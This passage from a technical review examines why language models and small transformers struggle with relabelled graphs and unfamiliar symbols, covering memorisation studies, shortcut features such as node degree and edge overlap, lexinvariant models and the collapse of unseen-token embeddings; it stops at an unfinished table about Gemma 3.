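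In a well-known puzzle, the solver must find the fastest of 25 horses when only a few can race at once. GPT-4 and Claude did worse when the horses were replaced with bunnies or other animals. Another version also changed the numbers, for instance to 36 animals and races of six, which may have made the puzzle harder.

### Replacing real names in documents

Famous puzzles are unusual, so a test on ordinary text is useful. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing its people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. Events had to stay in the same order, and related numbers still had to add up, such as 14 casualties made up of 9 injured and 5 dead.

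The correct answer changed with the document for some questions and stayed the same for others, even though everything around it was new. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions that required some reasoning rather than just finding a phrase in the document.

| Model | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −8.0 | +0.4 |
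| Qwen3.5 27B | −6.6 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.6 | +1.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 |

All nine models in the study lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points when the answer changed, and every drop was statistically significant. When the answer stayed the same, only three models had a significant drop.

The difference may arise because a model can answer questions about a real document from the text or from memory of its training data, while a fictitious version leaves only the text. Another possible reason is that a changed answer is often an invented name, which is improbable text for the model to produce. This would fit McCoy and colleagues' finding that the probability of the output matters more than that of the input. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and the two groups contain different questions, so other differences between the groups may also contribute.

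Reciting remembered answers is unlikely to explain most of the models' errors on the fictitious documents. When models got a reasoning question about a fictitious document wrong, they gave the answer from the real document in only 1.0 to 3.2% of cases. The researchers suspected that the invented names might have kept models from remembering the real facts, so they tested four models with the real names left in place and only the numbers and dates changed. The rate was still between 1.95 and 3.22%. The results are weaker evidence about the real documents, where a remembered answer counts as correct.

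The study's purest test of relabelling changed only the names in 400 questions, and the answers stayed the same. OLMo 3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points. The other two models tested, OLMo 3 7B Think and Qwen3.5 35B, lost 1.3 and 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. Changing only the numbers and dates lowered Qwen's score by 4.5 points but caused no significant loss for either OLMo model. On this evidence, new names alone have a modest effect at most.

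Tighidet and colleagues tested whether the loss was larger when the original names were more common in training, as one might expect if models attach knowledge to names. They used OLMo 3 7B Think, whose training text is searchable, and found no clear relationship (correlation −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). But they had deliberately chosen famous subjects, and a wider range of names might have given a different result.

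More reasoning did not close the gap either. Across all questions, GPT-OSS 20B scored 3.1 points lower on fictitious documents at its lowest reasoning setting and about 4.4 points lower at medium and high. The differences between settings were not statistically significant.

### When memorising and reasoning go together

Experiments that deliberately make models memorise show that a model can remember an answer and work it out at the same time.

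*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights." If B were a knight, both would be knights, but then A's statement would be false, which is impossible for a knight. So B is a knave, which makes A's statement true and A a knight. In general, a solution must make $K_i \Leftrightarrow S_i$ true for everyone on the island, where $K_i$ means that person i is a knight and $S_i$ is that person's statement.

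The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size and then made small changes to them. They defined a memorisation score as

$$\text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency}),$$

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 45 of those after the change, its score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

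A positive score doesn't prove memorisation. A model with an independent 70% chance of solving each puzzle, original or changed, would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 without having memorised anything. But a model like this could not score above 0.25, whatever its chance of success. The fine-tuned models reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people, so some memorisation is likely.

Yet the models also got better at new puzzles as they memorised more. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers, even when the training examples contained only answers and no reasoning. Llama's memorisation score rose even though, after the puzzles were changed, it failed on a smaller share of those it had solved. This can happen because the score is accuracy on the training puzzles multiplied by that share. If accuracy rises from 30 to 100% while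 the share falls from 80 to 60%, the score rises from 0.24 to 0.60.

New wording, including unusual personal names, hurt performance less than changing part of a statement so that the solution changed. This is evidence against a memory tied strictly to names, but it doesn't show that the model was reasoning. If only the names change, the model may still recall the old pattern of knights and knaves from the remaining words, and that pattern is still correct. Tests that only change names can therefore miss some memorisation.

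Accuracy fell to almost zero when the puzzle defined knights as liars and knaves as truthful. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models kept to the usual idea of a knight. The same thing happened in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment with swapped Python functions.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, looked inside much smaller models to see how they memorise. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add four-digit numbers, but gave 5% of the 40,000 training sums random wrong answers. For example, the training data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct one, so a model could reproduce these answers only by memorising them.

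The models first learned to add. After 4,000 training steps they gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although they had seen only wrong answers to them. They began to memorise the wrong answers after about 5,000 steps. By the end of training they reproduced those answers but still added new numbers correctly.

Even then, they still calculated the correct answer internally. Du and colleagues read out the model's leading answer at each layer, or stage of its computation. At layer 2, this was the correct first digit for about half of the corrupted sums and the memorised one for about a tenth. At the next layer, the memorised digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

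A second task tested whether memory depended on this calculation. To find out who Adam's mentor has a crush on, a model must first work out that the mentor is Drew and then that Drew has a crush on Helen. When the researchers removed the traces of the intermediate person, in this case Drew, from the model's internal numbers, it became less able to recall a memorised wrong answer, even though recalling it shouldn't require that person. Further tests indicated that the memory was spread over several parts of the input and intermediate results, rather than stored like a look-up table with one key for each answer.

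These models were tiny and learned a single task, so large language models may store knowledge differently. Still, the results weaken the idea that a new token simply fails to match a stored entry. They also suggest that a model that loses something it memorized can still answer correctly if it has learned a good general method.

### Where the explanation fits

The explanation fits swapped built-in functions and redefined knights well, because the familiar words have strong established uses that contradict the prompt. It also fits famous puzzles, whose names and phrases recur in training text and may lead a model to recall an answer that no longer applies. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning models on 158 subtly edited puzzles, and they averaged only 28%, although the edits changed the problems themselves and were not relabellings.

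Random graphs are different because relabelling replaces one unfamiliar graph with another, so the model has no stored answer to lose. With twenty nodes there are 190 possible edges and therefore $2^{190}$, or about 1.6 × 10^57, labelled graphs. A particular random graph of that size is almost certainly absent from the training data, and so is its relabelled copy. Five-node graphs could be an exception, because only 728 connected ones exist even when different labellings count separately, and some of those will have appeared in textbooks and exercises.

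A stored procedure is a more plausible explanation than a stored answer, but it doesn't explain the results of Thushalika and colleagues well either. Their relabelled copies were permutations, so both graphs used the same numbers, and a procedure that works only with small whole numbers as node names could have been applied equally to both. Such a procedure could better explain why GPT-5-nano found shortest paths less often when Yuan and colleagues named the nodes with random large numbers. But Gemini 2.5 Pro ran short programs just as well when unfamiliar characters replaced the operators, so at least some of its procedures don't depend on the usual symbols.

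A direct test could use the Petersen graph, which has ten nodes with three neighbours each and appears in many textbooks and software manuals. A model could be asked for the length of the graph's shortest cycle, first with a common textbook numbering and then with the node numbers randomly permuted. The same test could be run on random ten-node graphs whose nodes also have three neighbours each. If the model's knowledge of the Petersen graph is attached to the usual numbering, renumbering should lower accuracy on that graph but not on the random ones.

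## Do models use shortcuts in place of the structure?

Small transformers often use shortcuts. Several research groups trained them on logic and graph problems, and the models learned to predict answers from surface counts, then failed on problems where those counts pointed to the wrong answer. The evidence for large language models is less direct, and nobody appears to have tested whether a shortcut causes their errors on graph isomorphism.

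A shortcut feature is a surface property that correlates with the right answer in familiar data but does not determine it. Training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the answer, whether or not it relates to why the answer is correct. A simple count is often easier to learn than an algorithm with many steps. A model can also apply a shortcut to problems it has never seen, so shortcuts, unlike remembered answers, could affect its answers on random graphs.

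### Counting rules instead of applying them

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a small early language model, on simple logic problems. Each problem gives some facts, such as "Alice is smart", and some rules, such as "If smart, evil", and asks whether a further statement about Alice follows. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't affect the answer. Forward chaining solves every problem of this kind by applying each rule whose conditions are known to be true, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating.

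BERT can represent this method. The researchers set its weights by hand so that nearly every layer performs one round of forward chaining, and proved that a version with n layers solves any problem needing at most n − 2 steps. They then tested whether ordinary training finds such a solution.

They generated two sets of 560,000 problems. For one set they chose the facts and rules at random and worked out which statements followed. For the other they first decided which statements should be true, then chose facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce any problem within the size limits. The table shows percentage accuracy by number of reasoning steps.

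| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A model that had learned forward chaining would do well in every row. A model trained on both sets together scored high on both, but its accuracy at six steps was only 55% on a third set, made by slightly changing the answers-first method.

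Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical features such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse, so problems with more rules tend to have the answer "true". In the rules-first set, the answer was "true" for half of the problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80.

To test whether BERT used this feature, they built a balanced set in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. At six steps, the model trained on the original rules-first set scored 88.3% on the balanced problems, down from 95.5%. On the answers-first problems, a model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1%, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on the original set. BERT was using the number of rules, but removing that feature closed only about a quarter of the gap to the 99% scored by a model trained on answers-first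 problems. Other features may account for the rest, but the experiment did not identify them.

Removing several features at once quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a share p of the problems with some feature value have the answer "true", where p is more than half. To keep the same number of problems but make half of the answers "false", the experimenter has to generate about

$$\frac{0.5}{1-p}$$

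times as many. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, so the factor is about 5.5. For those whose rules also have an average length in a certain narrow range, it is 20, and for those that also have exactly 58 rules it is 56. An experimenter can only balance features that someone has thought of, and Zhang and colleagues argue that there are too many to list.

BERT had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to write out forward chaining on similar problems, but tested them on new symbols rather than on problems generated in a different way.

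### How often the text mentions a node

In a random graph, a node with many neighbours appears in many edges, so the text mentions it often. Such a node is also more likely to have a path to any other node. In *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (2023), Wang, Feng and colleagues suspected that models count mentions instead of following paths. Their benchmark, NLGraph, includes two sets of 120 questions designed to make this shortcut fail.

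The questions in one set are about the two ends of a chain, which are joined by a path but mentioned only once each. The other set uses pairs of nodes from separate cliques (densely connected groups). These nodes are mentioned often, but no path joins them. A model that relied only on how often nodes are mentioned would get nearly every question wrong. The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in per cent.

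| Prompt | Ordinary graphs | Chains (always "yes") | Cliques (always "no") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.7 | 51.7 | 60.8 |
| Instruction to think step by step | 66.0 | 92.5 | 52.5 |
| Solved examples | 83.3 | 45.0 | 73.3 |
| Solved examples with written steps | 85.3 | 40.8 | 85.0 |
| The same, majority of five answers | 82.7 | 44.2 | 83.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on spurious correlations. The low scores on chains fit this conclusion, but with two of the prompts the model did about as well on cliques as on ordinary graphs, and with another it did far better on chains. A response bias could produce much of this pattern, because every question within a special set has the same correct answer. The model seems to have leaned towards "yes" when told to think step by step, and towards "no" when given the written examples.

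Chains are also harder for a model that does follow paths, because their ends may be many steps apart, while two nodes in a dense random graph are usually only one or two steps apart. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* that newer models also lost accuracy on very long chains, even though each node led to only one other. All the models they tested did almost perfectly when the edges were listed in path order, so finding the next edge in a shuffled list is itself difficult.

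On NLGraph's hardest ordinary connectivity problems, the same researchers asked for a complete path, which a model cannot produce by counting mentions. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 99%, and GPT-4o scored 75%. The scores from 2023 are therefore weak evidence about later reasoning models.

### Two ways to predict connectivity

Small models trained from scratch give clearer evidence because researchers control all their training data. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (first titled *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*), Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked out when training leads to an algorithm rather than a shortcut.

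Their models read an adjacency matrix $A$ and predict whether a path joins each pair of nodes. Each diagonal entry of $A$ is 1, as if every node had an edge to itself. The entry for nodes u and v in $A^k$ then counts the k-step walks from u to v, including walks that pause at a node. It is above zero exactly when v is at most k steps from u. In the chain 0-1-2-3, for example, the entry for nodes 0 and 3 is zero in $A$ and $A^2$ but 1 in $A^3$.

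The diameter of a graph here means the largest distance between any two nodes that a path joins. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can be right about every graph of diameter up to $3^L$. The model starts with the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and A. With suitable weights, and leaving out a constant factor, the first layer's attention step computes

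$$(I + A^2)\,[\,I,\; A\,] = [\,I + A^2,\; A + A^3\,].$$

The highest power has gone from 1 to 3, and each further layer triples it. Ye and colleagues also proved that a model with $L$ layers and no negative weights fails on some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$. In practice, an ordinary two-layer transformer had the same limit of $3^2 = 9$ steps.

The shortcut uses node degrees. If a layer treats all node names alike and its weights are not negative, its weights must be the sum of two parts. One part passes information along edges and builds up the powers of A. The other ignores the edges between particular nodes and adds up whole rows, using a matrix J that contains only ones. If $d_u$ is the number of ones in row u of A, then

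$$(AJA)_{uv} = d_u d_v,$$

so this part predicts a path when both nodes have many neighbours. In the six-cycle and in the two separate triangles, every row of A has three ones, and the product is 9 for every pair of nodes. The prediction is the same in both graphs, although no path joins one triangle to the other.

Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on sparse random graphs with 20 nodes. The models almost always got every pair right on new graphs of the same kind, but almost never on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques. A ten-node chain has diameter 9, which two layers are enough to handle.

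The training data accounts for this failure. When the path between two nodes is too long for the model to follow, the degree part can still predict "connected", so training strengthens it. Training on graphs in several pieces weakens it, because there it predicts paths that don't exist. The same model trained only on graphs of diameter up to 9 handled the two chains correctly and also did better on cliques.

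Training only on very easy graphs did not work either. A one-layer model can handle distances up to 3, but it did not learn to handle distance 3 when the distances in its training graphs stopped at 2. Adding layers without restricting the data also failed. Graphs beyond the model's limit can't be the reason, because three layers can handle distances up to 27 and no 20-node graph has a diameter above 19.

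The performance of other small models also depends on the kind of graph they are trained on. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalization on separate chains, even though the models were trained on chains. According to *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, small transformers can learn to search a graph when trained on the right distribution. These results don't show which method a large language model uses on a graph written as text.

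### Changing the feature but not the answer

A more direct way to test for a suspected shortcut is to change the feature it relies on while keeping the correct answer the same. Cheng and Zhang (2026) did this in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* with five versions of a four-layer transformer. Each had to decide which of two nodes could be reached from a starting node by following one-way edges.

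The researchers tried to generate problems without surface clues, but the correct node still tended to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one. To see which models used this clue, they made pairs of problems by redirecting one or two edges that were not on the correct path, so that the correct node had fewer incoming edges than the wrong one in one version and more in the other.

This change strongly affected the accuracy of a model that answered immediately and of one that first processed six meaningless pause tokens. A model that wrote out its steps was hardly affected, but it still used a different shortcut, choosing its first step partly by how many edges entered and left each option. Two other models fed their internal numbers back through the network several times instead of writing words. Neither shortcut affected them much, and they did best on paths longer than those in training.

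In *Surface Cues Over Structure*, Roy and Saifuddin (2026) asked six large language models to predict who had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from graphs of the connections between brain regions. The graphs came from 768 people, 280 of whom had ADHD. Showing the regions' names or rescaling the numbers changed the predictions without helping the models separate people with ADHD from those without it. Altering the connections of regions relevant to ADHD changed no more predictions than altering those of random regions.

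This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a failure on a task with a known algorithm would be, because the graph alone may not contain enough information for a diagnosis, and a sound method could also use the information in the names and rescaled numbers.

### Programs that look alike

Comparing two programs is closer to graph isomorphism, because the question is again whether two different texts have the same content. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. Pairs that differed only in variable names were the easiest, and the best model got 91.2% of them right. The models tended to judge equivalent programs as not equivalent when their structures were very different.

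*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil et al., 2025) reports errors in the opposite direction. Models almost always recognized that two identical programs were equivalent, but their accuracy fell sharply after up to five small edits. Some edits changed what a program does, such as replacing `a < b` with `a >= b`, and the models often still called the programs equivalent.

A model that judged programs by how similar they look would make both kinds of error. But heavily restructured programs are also harder to compare properly. In the second test, all of the identical pairs but only half of the edited pairs were equivalent, so the accuracy of a model that always answered "equivalent" would fall from 100% to 50%.

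The good results on renamed variables may not carry over to graphs. A program keeps its keywords, layout and line order when its variables are renamed, but an edge list consists almost entirely of names, so relabelling can change nearly all of it.

### Overlap between two edge lists

Relabelling a graph doesn't change its vertex degrees, so a model that compared degrees would tend to answer "isomorphic" for a relabelled copy. Models called most relabelled copies non-isomorphic, and any shortcut that explains this must depend on the vertex names.

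One candidate shortcut is overlap, the number of edges that appear in both lists. In ordinary text, two lists of the same things usually share most of their entries, so a model might learn to treat lists with little in common as different. No published experiment appears to have tested this hypothesis.

The expected overlap is easy to calculate. A graph with n nodes has N = n(n − 1)/2 possible edges. If it has m actual edges, a random relabelling moves each one to any of the N positions with equal probability, so the chance that it lands on one of the original m is m/N. The expected number of shared edges is therefore

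$$m \times \frac{m}{N} = \frac{m^2}{N}.$$

For a graph with 10 nodes and 15 edges, the number of node pairs, N, is 45, so a randomly relabelled copy shares on average 15 × 15 / 45 = 5 edges with the original. Most relabelled copies share between about two and eight edges, whereas an exact copy shares all 15. The formula also holds for the four-cycle, which has three labelled forms. One shares all four edges with the original and the other two share two each, so the average is 8/3, which equals 4 × 4 / 6.

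Two graphs with 10 randomly named nodes and 15 edges share five edges on average, whether they are unrelated or one is a relabelled copy of the other, so counting shared edges doesn't help to tell these cases apart. A model that answered "isomorphic" only when most edges matched would reject nearly all pairs of both kinds. That fits the near-perfect specificity and low sensitivity that Thushalika and colleagues reported, but so does a fixed preference for answering "non-isomorphic".

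If models rely on edge overlap, they should also accept more relabelled copies of small or dense graphs. On average, the share of edges that appear in both the original graph and the relabelled copy is m/N, the density of the graph. A connected graph with five nodes has at least 4 of the 10 possible edges, so the average is at least 40%. With 20 nodes, it can be as low as 10%. Small graphs are also easier to match properly, so comparing results by size alone would not show whether models rely on overlap.

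Overlap probably doesn't explain all of Llama's answers. With the longer prompt, Llama accepted relabelled copies far more often than non-isomorphic pairs with equal degree sequences. If overlap was similar in the two groups, Llama must have used something else as well. But Thushalika and colleagues did not report overlap or density, and overlap would have been higher in the five-node graphs among their relabelled pairs.

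### Varying overlap with the structure fixed

An experiment could separate the effect of edge overlap from that of structure by using relabelled copies that share different numbers of edges with the original. The table shows four graphs to compare with the six-cycle 0-1, 1-2, 2-3, 3-4, 4-5, 0-5. Every node in all of these graphs has two neighbours.

| Second graph | Edges | Shared edges | Correct answer |
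|---|---|---|---|
| Six-cycle, with 0 and 1 exchanged | 0-1, 0-2, 1-5, 2-3, 3-4, 4-5 | 4 | Isomorphic |
| Six-cycle, relabelled further | 0-2, 0-3, 1-4, 1-5, 2-4, 3-5 | 0 | Isomorphic |
| Two triangles | 0-1, 0-2, 1-2, 3-4, 3-5, 4-5 | 4 | Non-isomorphic |
| Two triangles, relabelled | 0-2, 0-4, 1-3, 1-5, 2-4, 3-5 | 0 | Non-isomorphic |

A model that relied only on overlap would give the same answer for both graphs with four shared edges, and the same answer for both graphs with none. A model that matched the structure would accept both six-cycles and reject both pairs of triangles. A model with a fixed preference for one answer would give that answer all four times.

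The same design works for larger graphs. In a graph with 10 nodes and three neighbours per node, exchanging two node names leaves at least 9 of the 15 edges unchanged, and further exchanges lower the overlap. Swapping the ends of two edges can produce a non-isomorphic graph that shares 13 edges with the original. Exchanging names in that graph then gives more graphs that are not isomorphic to the original but have the same range of overlaps as its relabelled copies. All edge lists should be sorted and equally long, so that order and length can't affect the comparison.

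If models accepted more true copies as overlap rose, they could be using the shortcut, or the copies could simply be easier to match properly. When only two names are exchanged, for example, most nodes already correspond to the node with the same name. The non-isomorphic graphs are therefore the more important test. If the rate of "isomorphic" answers also rose with overlap for these graphs, by about as much as for the true copies, the models would be responding to shared edges rather than to the structure.

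## Why can unfamiliar symbols be hard for a transformer to handle?

A transformer represents each token as a vector, called an embedding, which becomes useful only through training. A token that never occurred in training may have a poor embedding, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the model will give the same answer when symbols are renamed. Training on varied symbols can still teach a model to ignore particular names. Experiments on small transformers show these difficulties clearly, but the difficulties probably don't explain the errors on relabelled graphs, because the nodes in those graphs were labelled with common numbers.

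### What renaming changes inside the model

Renaming a node changes the embeddings a transformer starts from, and moving a name within the list changes its position in the input. To choose the next token, the model compares its final internal vector with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. Many models use the same table for embeddings and output vectors.

Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, call a model lexinvariant if

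$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = p(\pi(x_1), \ldots, \pi(x_n))$$

for every one-to-one renaming π of its tokens. Such a model considers "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" equally probable, because each is a consistent respelling of the other. The researchers built one by giving every character a new random embedding in each text, so that no character could have a lasting meaning. After 511 characters, its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely characters it was choosing between) was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. It had worked out much of what each character stood for from the context alone. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens the gap closed far more slowly, and Huang and colleagues consider full lexinvariance too strong for most practical uses.

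A model with ordinary embeddings can tell two symbols apart only if their embeddings differ, but the same differences allow it to treat the symbols differently when it shouldn't, as Işık and Li (2026) explain in *Names Don't Matter*. They trained small transformers to find truth values that make a logical formula true. A standard model solved 95.6% of the test problems after training on ordinary data, but only 41.6% after training on data in which the names had been changed so that they always first appeared in the same order in the answers. The logic of the training problems was the same in both cases. Randomly renaming the symbols during training brought the score back to 93.9%. The standard model had evidently learned to rely on the order of the names, and varied training data removed most of that dependence.

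Işık and Li also designed a transformer that cannot depend on the names. It makes one copy of the text for each interchangeable symbol, giving that symbol one embedding and all the other interchangeable symbols a shared placeholder. The same weights process every copy, and the model then averages information across them. Renaming the symbols only reorders the copies, which doesn't affect the average, so the answer stays the same except that its symbols are renamed too. This model solved 98.0% of the problems after training on data with the fixed name order. With S symbols and a text of length L, attention takes time proportional to SL² instead of L², which would be too slow for programs with hundreds of variables.

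A model can be highly accurate without being invariant. To measure invariance, the researchers used a score from Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*. The experimenter renames a problem in n ways, reverses the renaming in each answer, and counts the number u of different answers that remain. The score is

$$1 - \frac{u-1}{n-1}.$$

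GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of the logic problems but scored 43% for invariance with three symbols, 30% with four and 1% with five. Many of these problems have several solutions, so a changed answer isn't necessarily wrong. For example, "a is true" is a correct answer to the formula "a or b" both before and after a and b are swapped. Undoing the swap turns the second answer into "b is true", which doesn't match the first, so the invariance score is zero even though both answers were right.

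### How graph neural networks avoid the problem

A graph neural network has no embeddings for node names. If every node in the triangle with a tail (edges 0-1, 0-2, 1-2 and 0-3) starts with the number 1 and then adds up its neighbours' numbers, nodes 0 to 3 get 3, 2, 2 and 1. Renaming the nodes moves these numbers to other names, but the total is still 8.

*Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (Morris, Lipman and colleagues, 2021) uses σ for a renaming of the nodes. In this notation, the total is invariant, f(σ·G) = f(G), meaning that renaming the nodes doesn't change it. The separate node values are equivariant, f(σ·G) = σ·f(G), meaning that they are rearranged in the same way as the nodes.

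Such networks can mistake different graphs for the same one, as with the six-cycle and the two triangles, which is the opposite of the mistake made by the language models that rejected relabelled copies. As *What Functions Can Graph Neural Networks Generate?* (2022) describes, a network that starts all nodes with the same numbers therefore cannot compute the smallest number of edges one must cut to split a graph in two. The answer is two for the six-cycle and zero for the two triangles, but the network gives the same value for both.

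### Learning to ignore names

A transformer has to learn this indifference to names from data. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) studied when it can do so, using tasks made from templates with blanks. The correct output is 1 for the template `α=1; β=-1; print(α)` and −1 for another that ends in `print(β)`. The training examples fill the blanks with variable names, and the test uses names that never occurred in training.

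The researchers proved that a wide enough transformer can learn any finite set of such templates, provided that no text fits two of them and the answers are numbers. For a text x, let f(x) be the model's answer and f*(x) the correct one. With high probability,

$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}},$$

where n is the number of training examples, δ is a small allowed chance of failure and C depends on the task. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol fills a blank in an example of a given template. If 100 equally common names fill two blanks, each name occurs in one example out of 50, so ρ is 50. With 10,000 names ρ is 5,000, and the second term is ten times smaller. More examples with the same few names reduce only the first term.

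The proof relies on comparisons between tokens. For the two-token texts AA and AB, a table with a 1 wherever two tokens are the same looks like this:

$$AA: \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad AB: \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

CC and CD give the same two tables as AA and AB, so a model that has learned to use these tables can judge symbols it has never seen. Attention gives a transformer access to these comparisons. A plain feed-forward network has no attention and reads the whole text as one long list of numbers. CC is no more similar to AA than to AB in that list, because it shares no symbol with either. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that feed-forward networks fail on unseen symbols in template tasks, however much training data they have.

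The positive theorem covers a one-layer transformer of unlimited width in which only the last layer learns. It guarantees success only for new names in known templates. A new pair of graphs is generally a new template, and covering all pairs of 20-node graphs would take an astronomical number of templates. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a transformer trained on some graphs can compare others.

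Tasks whose answer is an unseen symbol are harder. In the simplest such task, the model reads one token and must repeat it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, as the embeddings get longer, early training improves a simple transformer's copying of the training symbols but not of new ones. Training adjusts the model only in the directions of the embeddings it has seen. In a space with many dimensions, a new random embedding is almost perpendicular to all of these, so the adjustments hardly affect it.

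Transformers carry out attention in parallel units called attention heads. Adding one adjustable number to each head solves this copying problem by letting the head pass any embedding straight through. A second number makes it easier to detect that two tokens are the same. Adding both to GPT-2 increased its 117 million adjustable numbers by only 288, and lowered its perplexity from 64.0 to 60.5 on a small collection of Wikipedia text and from 16.8 to 16.4 on a larger one.

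### How unseen tokens become alike

Lazić and colleagues found another obstacle when they trained small transformers to write out forward chaining. Each symbol was a single token. The models learned from problems with 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 different symbols, and the researchers kept 100 other tokens for testing.

Every model did well with familiar symbols, but standard models failed when even one symbol was new, because they had learned not to write tokens that were never correct in training. One problem gave "enchanting" as a fact and included the rule "If enchanting then U", where U stands for an unseen token. When asked whether U was true, the model miscopied the rule as "If enchanting then perfect", derived several irrelevant facts and answered "no". Most mistakes were wrong "no" answers like this one, given after a derivation that looked complete. In this task, "no" is the correct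 answer whenever a derivation doesn't reach the symbol in question, so these mistakes don't explain the preference for "non-isomorphic" in the graph tests.

Problems in which all the symbols were new revealed a further difficulty. Training had made the output vectors of the unseen tokens nearly identical, which Lazić and colleagues call collapse. Let $W_i$ and $W_j$ be the output vectors of two tokens that are never correct in the training data, and let a prime mark their values after one training step. The researchers proved that

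$$\|W_i' - W_j'\| \le (1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p)\,\|W_i - W_j\|.$$

Here η is the training step size and λ is the weight decay, which sets how strongly each step pulls the vectors towards zero. The model's final internal vector has length at most r, and p is the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. The distance between the two vectors shrinks whenever r²p < λ.

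The first part of the bound comes from weight decay, which multiplies both vectors, and therefore their difference, by 1 − ηλ. Each example also pushes the two output vectors away from the model's final vector, in proportion to the probabilities of the two tokens. These probabilities differ by at most pr times the distance between the output vectors. Multiplying by the length of the final vector, which is at most r, gives the term r²p. As the model fits its training data better, p approaches zero and weight decay dominates.

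For example, if η is 0.1, λ is 0.001 and r²p is 0.0002, each step multiplies the distance by at most 0.99992. After 10,000 steps at most 45% of the distance is left, and after 50,000 steps less than 2%.

Vectors can get closer together without pointing in more similar directions. For example, halving two vectors halves the distance between them but leaves the angle unchanged. The experiments tested direction by measuring cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was much higher among unseen tokens than among seen ones, even without weight decay, when the inequality doesn't guarantee any shrinking. Weight decay therefore can't be the only cause. Another possible cause is that each training example pushes all the unseen output vectors in the same direction.

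### Remedies for the collapse

The researchers gave the model copy attention, which adds the embeddings of selected input tokens directly to the model's final vector, so a symbol can reach the output without passing through every layer. With this change, models trained on 600 or more symbols could handle a single new symbol early in training, but only the model trained on 9,600 kept this ability as training went on. The table shows the results when every symbol was new.

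| Embeddings during training | Standard model | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | Failed | Failed with every vocabulary size |
| Frozen at their random starting values | Succeeded | Succeeded, with higher accuracy or fewer training symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps throughout | Succeeded with enough training symbols | Succeeded |
| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps | Failed after the resets stopped | Succeeded except with the smallest vocabulary |

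Freezing and resetting both prevent collapse, but they also stop the model from storing information about particular symbols in the embeddings, so their success doesn't prove that collapse alone caused the failures. Collapse makes the task harder but not impossible. In the last row, the unseen vectors collapsed again after the resets stopped, to a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet most models with copy attention still told the symbols apart.

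However, models with frozen embeddings predicted the next token considerably worse on ordinary web text, because most words have a lasting meaning worth storing.

### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that were deliberately left unused in training. Lazić and colleagues compared their embeddings with those of 100 ordinary tokens and found signs of collapse among the unused tokens too. The table gives the average cosine similarity within each group.

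| Model size (parameters) | Unused tokens | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
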